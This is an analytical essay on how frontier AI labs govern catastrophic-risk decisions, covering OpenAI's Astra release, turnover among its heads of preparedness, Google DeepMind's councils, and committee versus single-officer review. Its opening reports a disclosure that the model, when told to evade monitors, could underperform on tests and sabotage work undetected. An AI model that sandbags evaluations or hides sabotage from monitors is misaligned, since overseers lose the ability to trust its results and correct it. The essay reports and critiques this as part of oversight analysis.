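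OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI weighed this against evidence that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later, it added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its detailed safety report on the model, that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

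Releasing a model with that weakness requires a judgment about remaining risk, which the framework assigns to the chief executive or a delegate after the SAG has given its view. But none of the four announcements, from 7 August to 3 September, mentions Altman, the SAG, the Safety and Security Committee or the head of preparedness. OpenAI wrote "we" throughout, as companies usually do, and the SAG may have met many times that month. Still, a reader can't tell whether the SAG recommended the release, opposed it and was overruled, or never gave an opinion, all of which the framework permits.

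### A rule without a judge

It is also unclear who decided that Astra's development could continue. Under the 2025 text, if a model reached Critical, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet written that standard, as the critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

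Some work on Astra continued through August under the new controls, while on 18 August OpenAI still described a revision of the framework as forthcoming. In the company's defence, it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and it had already imposed much stricter security. By September it had also said that safeguards for such a model must stop malicious users and quickly detect and contain unauthorized actions by the model itself. This was at least the outline of a standard, but OpenAI published it in the same post in which it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient, so outsiders could not examine the standard before the company announced that Astra had met it.

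A newer edition of the framework may have been in force by then. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) gave the framework's length as 29 pages, while the April 2025 text has 21. But the definition of Critical cyber capability that OpenAI used in August was the same as in the older text.

An officer with the authority to approve would have been useful here. Someone had to decide whether the new controls satisfied the rule, and the company had strong commercial reasons to conclude that they did. Under OpenAI's procedure, the chief executive makes that decision and is also responsible for commercial success.

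### Why the chief executive keeps the decision

OpenAI has explained this arrangement only briefly. One aim of the 2023 procedure was to have a final decision-maker. Both editions add that leadership can decide without the SAG, so that the group cannot "filibuster", a US Senate term for blocking a vote by talking indefinitely. OpenAI was presumably worried that a committee could hold up the company by failing to reach a view.

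The arrangement has advantages that OpenAI does not mention. The chief executive controls the money and staff that safeguards need, and the 2025 framework makes leadership responsible for providing them. A safety executive who could block a release but not fund a better filter might be able to do little except refuse. A single decision-maker also gives the board one person to hold responsible. In an emergency, the chief executive can halt a dangerous model without waiting for a meeting.

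But that last argument supports a narrower rule, under which OpenAI's leadership could skip the SAG to stop a model but would need its recommendation before releasing one. As written, the exception lets leadership skip the SAG in both cases.

The main objection is that the head of preparedness has responsibility without authority. If Astra's safeguards failed and criminals used the model to shut down a hospital network, people would ask the head why the tests had missed the weakness. The head might have found it, reported it and been overruled. Because OpenAI doesn't publish the head's advice, nobody outside the company could distinguish bad work from good advice that the chief executive rejected. The head could threaten to resign, but this works only if OpenAI's leaders think the departure would harm the company.

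The objection is strong, but it doesn't follow that the head should approve releases. The job notice puts the head in charge of both the tests and the safeguards, so a head who also approved releases would be certifying their own work. The SAG is better placed to judge that work, at least on paper. OpenAI could require the SAG's consent for a release and send any disagreement to the Safety and Security Committee, with the head's assessment attached. The head would still only advise, but the chief executive could no longer overrule that advice without the directors hearing about it first.

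## How long safety executives stay: OpenAI's record beside other companies'

An executive who can only advise needs to know the company well and have colleagues' trust, both of which take time. Three people have been OpenAI's head of preparedness since October 2023, each for less than ten months, and the post appears to have been vacant for about a third of that period. The company's other main safety post, head of safety systems, has had fewer gaps, but it also changed hands in July 2026.

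### Three heads of preparedness

Aleksander Madry led the preparedness team from the start. In late May 2024, DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024) still listed him as head of preparedness and as a member of the new committee. In July, OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning without a public announcement. Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, describes this as a removal. It also cites a report in The Information that the move came days before US senators wrote to chief executive Sam Altman about safety concerns at the company, but that timing proves little about the motive. A former senior employee told the newsletter that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". This is one anonymous opinion, but it suggests that Madry's influence was partly personal and would not pass automatically to a successor.

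Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the same month. Tech Digest reported that he at first shared temporary oversight with Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems. The Information reported that a younger colleague, Tejal Patwardhan, managed the team day to day. In April 2025 Candela wrote on LinkedIn that he had changed jobs three weeks earlier and was now "an intern" on a team working on healthcare uses of AI. He said he chose the move because he had become a manager in 2009, had not contributed code for 11 years, and wanted to build things again. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that he had been closely involved in writing the new Preparedness Framework and would probably keep some connection with the work. Later that year he moved to lead recruiting.

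OpenAI then went more than ten months without a head of preparedness, possibly on purpose. The spokesperson said in April 2025 that the company had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group and that several teams now shared the preparedness work, so it may have seen little need for a separate head. OpenAI published its revised framework the same day, and nobody held the post for the first nine and a half months of the new rules.

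OpenAI had changed its mind by the end of the year. Altman advertised the job on 27 December 2025, warning that it would be "a stressful job" (Fortune, 2025). Mint's *'Things to move fast'* connects the search with former staff's complaints that OpenAI was doing too little about safety, and notes that the company also faced lawsuits over teenage suicides. On 3 February 2026, less than six weeks after the advertisement, Altman announced that he had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). A long search therefore doesn't seem to explain the long vacancy, unless OpenAI had been looking privately for months.

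Scandinaro had been on Anthropic's technical staff for about nine months, after working as a product manager at Google DeepMind. Altman called him "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere", and said they would work together on changes across the company. On 11 July the journalist Chen reported that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness. By 18 August Scandinaro no longer held the post, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). He had therefore served for at least five months and at most six and a half. His new brief is self-improving AI, meaning AI that can help to build more capable AI, according to Constantin's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). This is one of the three dangers the Preparedness Framework tracks, so he seems to have kept part of his old job. OpenAI does not appear to have explained why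 he gave up the rest, or named a successor.

### Safety systems and the July 2026 reorganization

The head of safety systems manages technical teams, but the job overlaps with preparedness. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, the post under Johannes Heidecke covered training models to behave as intended, scoring their answers against written rules, and testing for dangerous capabilities as part of preparedness.

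Weng held the post by May 2024 and left OpenAI that November. She later joined Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst, succeeded her. The Next Web reports that he held the post for two years. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) links his promotion to Weng's departure, which would put his tenure at about 20 months.

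Wired reported on 10 July 2026 that Heidecke had told staff he was leaving. His departure followed a reorganization that combined the safety and research teams. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose role expanded into a new post, vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese while the company looked for a permanent replacement.

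Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave his reasons in a memo to staff. He wrote that the company was training models much faster and releasing them more often, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He also told Wired that safety work should influence decisions about models, products and launches earlier and more directly.

There is a good practical case for putting a safety team inside research. If the team first sees a model a week before launch and finds that it readily helps with cyberattacks, it can do little except add filters or ask for a delay. If its members had worked with the researchers during training, they might have fixed the problem months earlier. Critics reply that such a team has less independence and less leverage to hold up a product. The Next Web also points out that OpenAI had now put its safety organization under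 a research leader twice in under two years.

Mark Chen explained the new structure but not why Heidecke left. Press accounts of the change give no reason from Heidecke himself, and "resigned" may be accurate or a euphemism. Gizmodo compared the job to drumming for the fictional band Spinal Tap, but conceded that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to release products sooner.

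Jain's status is also unclear. In August an OpenAI spokesperson called her "our head of safety", without the word "interim". She may have been given the post permanently, or the spokesperson may have shortened her title. OpenAI does not appear to have announced the end of its search.

### Did OpenAI disband the preparedness team?

In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, shortly after disclosing that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The company had divided the team's work, including biological and cyber risk, among senior staff in existing teams. The newspaper said OpenAI described the change as part of "streamlining" ahead of selling shares to the public.

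OpenAI denied the central claim on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told ETV Bharat and other outlets (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

The outlets that had repeated the story reacted differently. Engadget apologized for inaccurate information and wrote that the team had lost Scandinaro as its head but had not otherwise changed. Constantin added the denial but left her original article in place. She noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed that the work had been divided by subject.

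In both accounts, specialists still do the work and different people lead different subjects. The accounts differ on whether these people still form one team. "Disbanded" may exaggerate what happened in July, because OpenAI had already described preparedness in April 2025 as the work of several teams, and Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job.

But "the only change" was a large one, because the head of preparedness was the person whose whole job was to consider catastrophic risks together. Some risks span more than one field. For example, a model might be able to break into a laboratory's computers and understand the virus research it found there. The cybersecurity and biology leaders could each judge the risk in their own field tolerable. Jain can consider the combined risk, but she also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

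Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, presented the restructuring as an improvement. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes him as saying that the company's progress required stronger safeguards and that the change would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together. Mark Chen had made much the same argument in July. The argument explains why specialists should sit closer to the researchers, but they could do that and still have a head of preparedness.

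### The tenures compared

The comparison below covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored had no executive risk officer, and the chief responsible AI officers at Microsoft and G42 have a wider job. Terms are counted in months from start to end, or to October 2026 for people who may still be in post.

| Post | Holder | Term | Months | How it ended |
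|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, head of preparedness | Aleksander Madry | October 2023 to July 2024 | 9 | The company moved him to AI reasoning |
| | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to March 2025 | 8 | He moved to a healthcare team, by his account by choice |
| | *Vacant* | March 2025 to February 2026 | 10 | |
| | Dylan Scandinaro | February to about the end of July 2026 | 6 | He moved to work on self-improving AI |
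| OpenAI, head of safety systems | Lilian Weng | May 2024 or earlier to November 2024 | At least 5 | She left the company |
| | Johannes Heidecke | November 2024 or earlier to July 2026 | At least 20 | He left the company after a reorganization |
| | Saachi Jain | July 2026 onward | 3 so far | Began as interim head |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Officer | Sam McCandlish | September 2023 to October 2024 | 13 | Jared Kaplan succeeded him |
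| | Jared Kaplan | October 2024 onward | 24, if still in post | No announced end |

Some of these dates are approximate. Madry's nine months are measured from OpenAI's announcement of the team in October 2023. Obsolete dates the team to December, when the first framework appeared, which would make his term seven months. Scandinaro's six months are based on the assumption that he stopped at the end of July.

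The three heads of preparedness served 9, 8 and 6 months, an average of 7.7. Including the 5 months known for Weng and the 20 known for Heidecke, OpenAI's five completed terms averaged at least 9.6 months. Without Heidecke, that minimum would be 7, so an average of so few people is not very informative.

Unfinished terms make the problem worse. If we exclude Kaplan because his term may not be over, Anthropic's average is 13 months, but it rests on McCandlish alone and leaves out the longest stay in the table. If we count Kaplan's 24 months so far, the average is 18.5, but it will keep rising for as long as he stays. Counting Jain's three months so far would lower OpenAI's average to 8.5, although she might serve for five years.

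The same difficulty affects any comparison with chief risk officers in banks or chief information security officers. Those jobs are much older, so some holders have had the chance to serve for a decade, while nobody could have served more than about three years in a post created in the autumn of 2023. A fair comparison would cover only the first three years of newly created posts, and published averages for established professions are rarely limited in that way.

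For the preparedness post, the share of time it was vacant is more useful than the average tenure. In the about 35 months from late October 2023 to early October 2026, the post had a head for 23 months and was empty for the other 12, assuming OpenAI has made no unannounced appointment since Scandinaro.

OpenAI kept releasing models during both gaps. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, three weeks after Candela had moved. OpenAI published no safety report for it, saying the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. GPT-6 Astra, the company's most dangerous release so far, came out in September 2026, after Scandinaro had given up the post. Neither launch required the head's consent, so a vacancy could not delay them, though other people may have done the head's work just as well.

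### Why they leave

Short stays are common at OpenAI outside safety too. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, left in August 2026 after eight months, about as long as the average head of preparedness. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, stayed less than a year. Brad Lightcap, a former chief operating officer who had been there far longer, left within days of them. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* attributes the recent changes more to strategy than to the industry's usual turnover, and cites a source who says OpenAI was clearing out underperforming leaders and should have done so long ago.

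Competition for staff adds to the turnover. Weng joined a startup, and OpenAI hired Scandinaro from its closest rival. John Schulman, who was head of alignment science in May 2024, left for Anthropic that August and had joined Murati's startup by the following February.

But job offers from rivals can't explain the turnover in preparedness, because all three heads left the post for other work inside OpenAI. The company could have tried to keep them where they were. It apparently preferred to move Madry, and it let Candela choose. Two of the three went to work on making AI more capable or more useful, which suggests that OpenAI at least sometimes valued them more in other roles.

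Disagreement over safety has driven other people out. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team's work on controlling AI smarter than people, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That August, a former researcher claimed that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). More recently, David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany new models, resigned after more than three years. He complained that OpenAI moves from one launch to the next without enough care (Engadget, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He considered staying to argue for change but concluded that the pace of work made this nearly impossible (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*).

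None of the six people who have held OpenAI's two main posts appears to have given such a reason in public. Their silence is weak evidence, though, because people who still work for a company have good reasons not to criticize it, and doing so may be risky. In October 2026 three OpenAI researchers said that the company had fired them and that "fear and unclear rules" were hindering safety work. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right, but the firings might lead a cautious employee to keep quiet either way.

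Burnout among these executives is plausible but poorly documented. Altman called the preparedness job stressful before anyone had accepted it, and Mark Chen described in his memo a workload that was growing as release cycles shortened. In August 2026, the Financial Times found growing frustration and burnout among OpenAI employees in general. Candela's is the closest to a personal account, but he described losing touch with hands-on work rather than exhaustion.

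Reorganization is the best-supported explanation. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024 and the AGI Readiness team that October. In September 2024 it had put Joshua Achiam in charge of a new mission alignment team, meant to promote the company's stated aim of benefiting all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company broke up the team about 16 months later and reassigned its seven employees. Achiam became "chief futurist" and resigned in July 2026. The preparedness post also changed repeatedly. OpenAI spread its work across teams in 2025, revived the job with a large salary that December, and returned to separate leaders for each subject the following summer.

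It seems most likely that OpenAI never settled what its head of preparedness was for, which made the post easy to drop whenever the organization changed. Gizmodo suggests, more generously, that the industry is immature and the places where safety work is needed keep changing. That may well be true, since a test that made sense for a chatbot in 2023 may be useless for an agent that can attack other companies' computers. But it explains why the tasks changed better than why the post kept disappearing. In February 2026 Altman said that he would sleep better with Scandinaro in charge of preparing for severe risks. Six months later the risks were plainly larger, and the company had no head of preparedness.

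Frequent turnover has drawbacks even when each move is sensible. Candela helped write the 2025 framework but left before it appeared. Scandinaro then had about half a year to learn how OpenAI applied it, and had probably given up the post by the time Astra's test results arrived in August. A former employee told Obsolete in 2025 that they "could never really tell what we had promised" or who was working on it, which someone who had been in charge for several years could at least have explained.

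Anthropic's officers have stayed longer, but this doesn't show that the company designed a better post. McCandlish and Kaplan are both co-founders, and each held the job alongside another senior position. Co-founders usually have more reason to stay than a manager hired from a rival, and a part-time duty is easier to keep for years than a stressful full-time job. We would need to see how long a non-founder stayed as RSO to tell whether the design of the post made a difference.

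## Google DeepMind's safety councils, and the choice between a committee and one officer

Google DeepMind's published rules contain no post like Anthropic's RSO or OpenAI's head of preparedness. The company has relied on internal councils to review catastrophic risk, so the job doesn't fall vacant when one person leaves. But its framework has not named the councils since September 2025, so outsiders can no longer tell from it who must agree before Google releases a dangerous model.

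### From a test result to a release

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published on 17 April, was the newest edition on the company's list in late July 2026. It is built around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without added safeguards could contribute to severe harm. A model reaches one of these levels when it can give people with modest resources enough help with a biological or chemical weapon to cause severe harm. Version 3.1 also added a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe.

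Before the first external release of a new frontier model, Google's testers check how close it is to each critical level. They set an alert threshold slightly below that level, to warn that a model may cross the critical level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches the alert threshold, staff analyze the risk and draw up a response plan, which usually consists of safeguards. If it reaches the critical level, they must also write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google may then release the model externally only if the "appropriate governance function" judges the remaining risk acceptable.

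This review has limits. The governance function can let a small group of trusted testers use a model before the full assessment. For misuse risks such as cyberattacks, the safeguards review covers external releases but not use inside Google or further training. If a model can greatly speed up AI research, the review also covers high-risk internal uses. When judging misuse risks, the company may consider that a rival already offers a similar model with weaker safeguards, much as Anthropic may in its Risk Reports.

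Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), response plans needed approval from corporate bodies "such as" the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council, which belongs to the parent company. This wording was already loose, since any one of the three, or some other body, could apparently approve a plan. Seven months later, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) replaced the three names with the term "appropriate governance function".

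| | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the response plan | Bodies such as the three councils | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who accepts the risk of a model at a critical level | The "appropriate corporate governance body" | The "appropriate governance function" | The "appropriate governance function" |
| Which releases need that approval | General release | All external releases and large-scale internal use, for the relevant risks | External releases and high-risk internal use, for the relevant risks, with an exception for small trials |
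| Who reviews how the company carries out the framework | The AGI Safety Council | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" |
| Individual accountable | None named | None named | None named |

Google therefore extended the review to more kinds of release while disclosing less about the reviewers. The change from "body" to "function" may be only stylistic, but a function could be a committee, a department or one person.

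Version 3.1 adds a one-paragraph section on governance, in which the company states that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". It doesn't publish the allocation. A member of GovAI, a research group on AI governance, liked much of the update but pointed out in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that this section doesn't specify who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The critic also noticed that the document now refers to "Google" where earlier editions had "Google DeepMind". Responsibility may have moved to the parent company, although the wording alone doesn't establish that.

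### The councils and their chairs

The Responsibility and Safety Council, the older and broader of Google DeepMind's two councils, checks research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's general rules for its AI work. In March 2026, Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page listed its co-chairs as Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from future systems. He already led it in April 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) described its work as analyzing risks and making recommendations on safety measures.

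These descriptions make both councils sound like advisers, but version 2.0 of the framework gave them, or bodies like them, the right to approve response plans. A council can do both. However, the framework no longer mentions them, and the only published accounts of their work now describe them as advising.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, states that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". This is the clearest recent statement about who approves a launch, although it comes from outside the framework. The forum may be the "appropriate governance function", or it may act only after that function has accepted the risk. The report also describes an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The council advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and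 risks of artificial general intelligence, and is separate from the forums that review launches.

*The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced on 5 August that Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, was giving up its daily management to become Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the unit and reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*. In September, Legg launched an institute to widen public discussion of AGI, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. It is unclear whether he still leads the AGI Safety Council, or whether the other chairs are the same as in March.

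### Gemini 3 Pro

Outsiders can learn about one of these decisions, the November 2025 release of Gemini 3 Pro, from the detailed test results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). In cybersecurity, the model solved 11 of 12 difficult challenges from an older set but none of 13 from a newer set when it had to complete them from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, and kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

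The judgment on biological and chemical weapons was harder. Google at first could not rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the critical level, but decided after more analysis that it hadn't. Under the revised framework, which gave more weight to expected real-world harm, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold. The new method may well be better, but it also made a warning less likely for a more capable model, so it matters who approved the change and who applied it.

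In its summary of the decision, the company writes, "we deemed Gemini 3 Pro was acceptable for deployment". Readers can examine the evidence in some detail, but they don't know whom to ask if they think the company misjudged it.

### The case for one officer

A named officer gives outsiders and staff somebody to ask. Suppose an engineer at Google DeepMind discovers that a filter that blocks questions about weapons has stopped working. She would know whom to call if one officer were in charge, but with several councils and a launch forum, she would first have to work out which of them is responsible, and she might assume that one of them already knows.

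Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom, and each student then heard another participant apparently have a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear it, 85% sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. Each of these groups had only 13 students, and they were strangers without assigned duties, unlike members of a safety council. A later review of such experiments, *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011), found that the effect was weaker when the emergency was dangerous. So a council with clear duties would probably do much better than the students. The risk is greater when nobody has been told which council must act, and Google's published rules don't specify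 this.

A single officer is also easier to hold accountable than a committee. If a model helps someone make a weapon, a board can dismiss an officer who approved the release carelessly, but it is much harder to punish eight committee members who each relied on the other seven.

An officer should also be faster, since she doesn't have to arrange a meeting, but the evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. In *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (2005), Blinder and Morgan had students make decisions alone and in groups of five. In one task they guessed when the mix of colored balls in an urn had changed, and in another they set interest rates for a simulated economy. The groups made better decisions on average and did not need more data than individuals before they acted, which suggests that committees need not be more hesitant. But Blinder and Morgan measured delay by how much new information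 arrived before a decision, not by time. Their result doesn't show that eight busy executives can meet at short notice, so the argument for an officer is strongest in emergencies. A launch that has been months in preparation can usually wait for a meeting.

### The case for a committee

The main argument for a committee is that few people understand all the relevant dangers. Google's framework covers biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and models that speed up AI research or escape human control. An officer who trained as a virologist would have to take much of the cybersecurity evidence on trust.

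Even a committee with the right experts can miss a risk, though, because groups tend to discuss what everybody already knows. Researchers study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the best choice becomes clear only if members combine facts that each of them holds alone. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, pooled 65 such studies with 3,189 groups. Groups whose facts were divided among members were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts. At a launch meeting, a biologist might know that a model's laboratory advice is unusually accurate, while a security engineer knows that the filter fails when users write in a rare language. Each fact may seem tolerable alone, so the group may not see the danger until somebody combines them.

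These experiments mostly involved people who had just met and had little at stake. A standing council can do better, for instance by requiring each specialist to submit findings in writing before the meeting. Without a rule like this, much of its members' expertise may go unused.

A committee also depends less on one person's judgment and incentives. An officer who is tired, overconfident or hoping for promotion may approve a bad release, whereas several members are less likely to have the same weakness at the same time. Blinder and Morgan found that groups made better decisions than individuals, which supports this to some extent, but their subjects were students managing a simulated economy, with no bonus or career at risk. A committee offers less protection against bad incentives if all its members report to the same executive or hold shares in the same company.

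Continuity is the advantage of a committee that recent history illustrates best. OpenAI's preparedness post was empty for about a third of its existence, but if one co-chair of the Responsibility and Safety Council left, the other could run the next meeting. But a vacant post is easier to notice than a council that has stopped meeting. OpenAI had to answer questions about its missing head of preparedness within weeks, while Google removed three councils from its framework without explaining whether their duties had changed.

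### If each reviewer misses one flaw in five

A committee could catch serious flaws that one officer would miss, but it could easily lose that advantage. If each reviewer has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw in a model, an officer working alone would miss it 20% of the time.

If any one of three independent reviewers can stop the launch, the flaw gets through only when all three miss it. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. If stopping the launch takes a majority, the flaw gets through whenever at least two reviewers miss it. The chance that exactly two miss it is 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.096, and adding the 0.008 for all three gives 0.104, or 10.4%. Compared with the officer's 20% error rate, a majority vote cuts the risk roughly in half and an individual veto cuts it by a factor of 25.

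Giving each reviewer a veto increases the chance of stopping a safe launch. Suppose each reviewer also has a 10% chance of objecting to a model that is in fact safe. The officer would wrongly stop 10% of safe launches. Three reviewers with a veto each would stop 27.1%, because the chance that none of them objects is only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. A majority vote would stop 2.8%.

These error rates assume that the reviewers fail independently, but in a company they often won't, because they probably all read the same test report. If the tests miss the flaw in 10% of cases, no reviewer can see it in those cases. Suppose that in the other 90%, each reviewer misses it about one time in nine, which keeps the individual error rate at 20%. The veto would then fail 10.1% of the time instead of 0.8%, and adding more reviewers would never bring the failure rate below 10%.

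Deference does similar damage. Suppose the evidence is independent again, but the chair speaks first. If she sees no problem, either of the other two members stays silent half the time after spotting the flaw. They don't defer to her when she objects. When the chair misses the flaw, each colleague has a 60% chance of raising no objection: 20% from missing it and 40% from spotting it but staying silent. The veto fails 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 7.2% of the time. The majority vote fails 20% of the time, as often as the officer alone.

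| | Flaw missed, independent reviewers | Flaw missed, shared test report | Flaw missed, deference to the chair | Safe launch stopped, independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Three reviewers, any one can stop | 0.8% | 10.1% | 7.2% | 27.1% |
| Three reviewers, majority vote | 10.4% | 13.1% | 20% | 2.8% |

People defer to a group even on much plainer questions. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) asked 123 students which of three lines matched another in length, after a group of actors had unanimously given the wrong answer. The students went along with the group in 36.8% of their answers, though people working alone were almost never wrong. When one other person in the room gave the right answer, students went along only about a quarter as often. A council can easily apply this finding by having members write down their verdicts before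 anyone speaks and having the chair speak last.

Members' reliance on the same evidence is harder to fix, because it requires running different tests rather than improving meetings. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google had outside groups test the model with their own methods. Their results agreed with Google's, which is more reassuring than agreement among three executives who had read the same report. The groups tested a slightly earlier version that Google judged similar enough to the final model, though tests of the final model would have been more reassuring.

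The case for a veto depends on how many launches are dangerous and how bad a miss would be. If 5 of every 100 planned launches had a serious flaw, three independent reviewers would let through about 0.5 flawed models under a majority vote and 0.04 under a veto. But the veto would also stop about 23 more safe launches, or roughly 48 for each additional flaw caught. Delaying 48 safe launches by a week or two would be justified to catch a flaw that could help start a pandemic, but not one that makes a chatbot rude. A company might therefore give each member a veto over catastrophic risks and use a majority vote for everything else. It would also have to protect members whose objections turn out to be wrong, since people who expect to be punished for false alarms will report fewer real dangers.

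### A committee that advises and a person who decides

The two arrangements can be combined, with a committee that gathers the evidence and advises, and a named person who decides and answers for the result. In OpenAI's framework, for example, the Safety Advisory Group advises and the chief executive decides. Anthropic combines them differently by requiring approval from both the chief executive and the RSO, who in effect form a committee of two in which each member has a veto.

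A good mixed design would make it easy to object to a launch but require work to dismiss the objection. Any committee member could send a launch back for another week of testing, after which the named person would decide. If this second look recognized 95% of the real flaws that members raised and cleared 80% of the false alarms, a company with three independent reviewers would release 5.8% of flawed models and stop 5.4% of safe ones, compared with 20% and 10% for an officer working alone. These figures are invented and make the design look a little better than it is, since a second look that relied on the same faulty tests would catch far fewer flaws.

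The weak point, as at OpenAI, is that the person who decides may want the launch. It would help if the board received every rejected objection before the release, along with the decider's written reasons. The company can also choose someone who isn't responsible for the product. At Google DeepMind, Kavukcuoglu oversees the development of the Gemini models and the Gemini app, so giving him the final decision would create this conflict. The chair of one of the safety councils would be a better choice, provided the company published the chair's name and allowed only Alphabet's board to overrule a refusal.

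## Responsible AI chiefs at Microsoft, Google and Meta

Microsoft, Google and Meta had all set up responsible AI offices by 2019, several years before frontier developers appointed officers for catastrophic risk. Microsoft's office still has its first leader and does much the same job. Google has split up and moved its teams several times, and Meta dispersed its team in 2023.

### Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI

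Natasha Crampton has led the office since 2019 as Microsoft's first chief responsible AI officer, according to ITU's *Natasha Crampton*. She signed the foreword to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) under that title, and Microsoft published a post by her on 1 September 2026. She has therefore held the role for about seven years, while OpenAI's heads of preparedness held theirs for less than eight months on average.

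Her office oversees the Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rulebook for building AI. Before launch, a product team must assess who could be harmed, measure how often problems occur, reduce them and submit the results for review. Microsoft rebuilt the Standard over the past year. Some rules now apply to every model, platform or application, and others only in particular situations, such as when a product can act as an agent. For the first time, the Standard also has a chapter on how Microsoft uses AI products made by other companies.

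Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (Microsoft, 2025) says that a corporate vice president in each division, called an "accountable executive", owns the risks of that division's products, rather than Crampton's office. These vice presidents sit on a Responsible AI Council that meets quarterly under Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. A board committee receives regular updates. This resembles the three lines of defense, with the product divisions in the first line and Crampton's office in the second.

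### A radiology tool under review

The office has most influence over what Microsoft calls sensitive uses. In its first *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, Microsoft (2024) explained that employees must refer a project for extra review if its foreseeable use or misuse could:

- seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, such as access to healthcare
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
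- restrict someone's human rights.

One such project was Smart Impression, a tool that uses a language model to draft the "impression" in a radiology report from the radiologist's findings. The impression summarizes the important findings and recommendations for the doctors treating the patient. The project qualified for review because it used generative AI to support healthcare decisions.

The reviewers and the product team identified several risks, including that a draft might not match the findings. If the draft left out which lung a tumor was in, for example, a surgeon might plan the wrong operation. For every release, the team ran automated tests and had practicing radiologists look for errors such as invented findings and missing locations.

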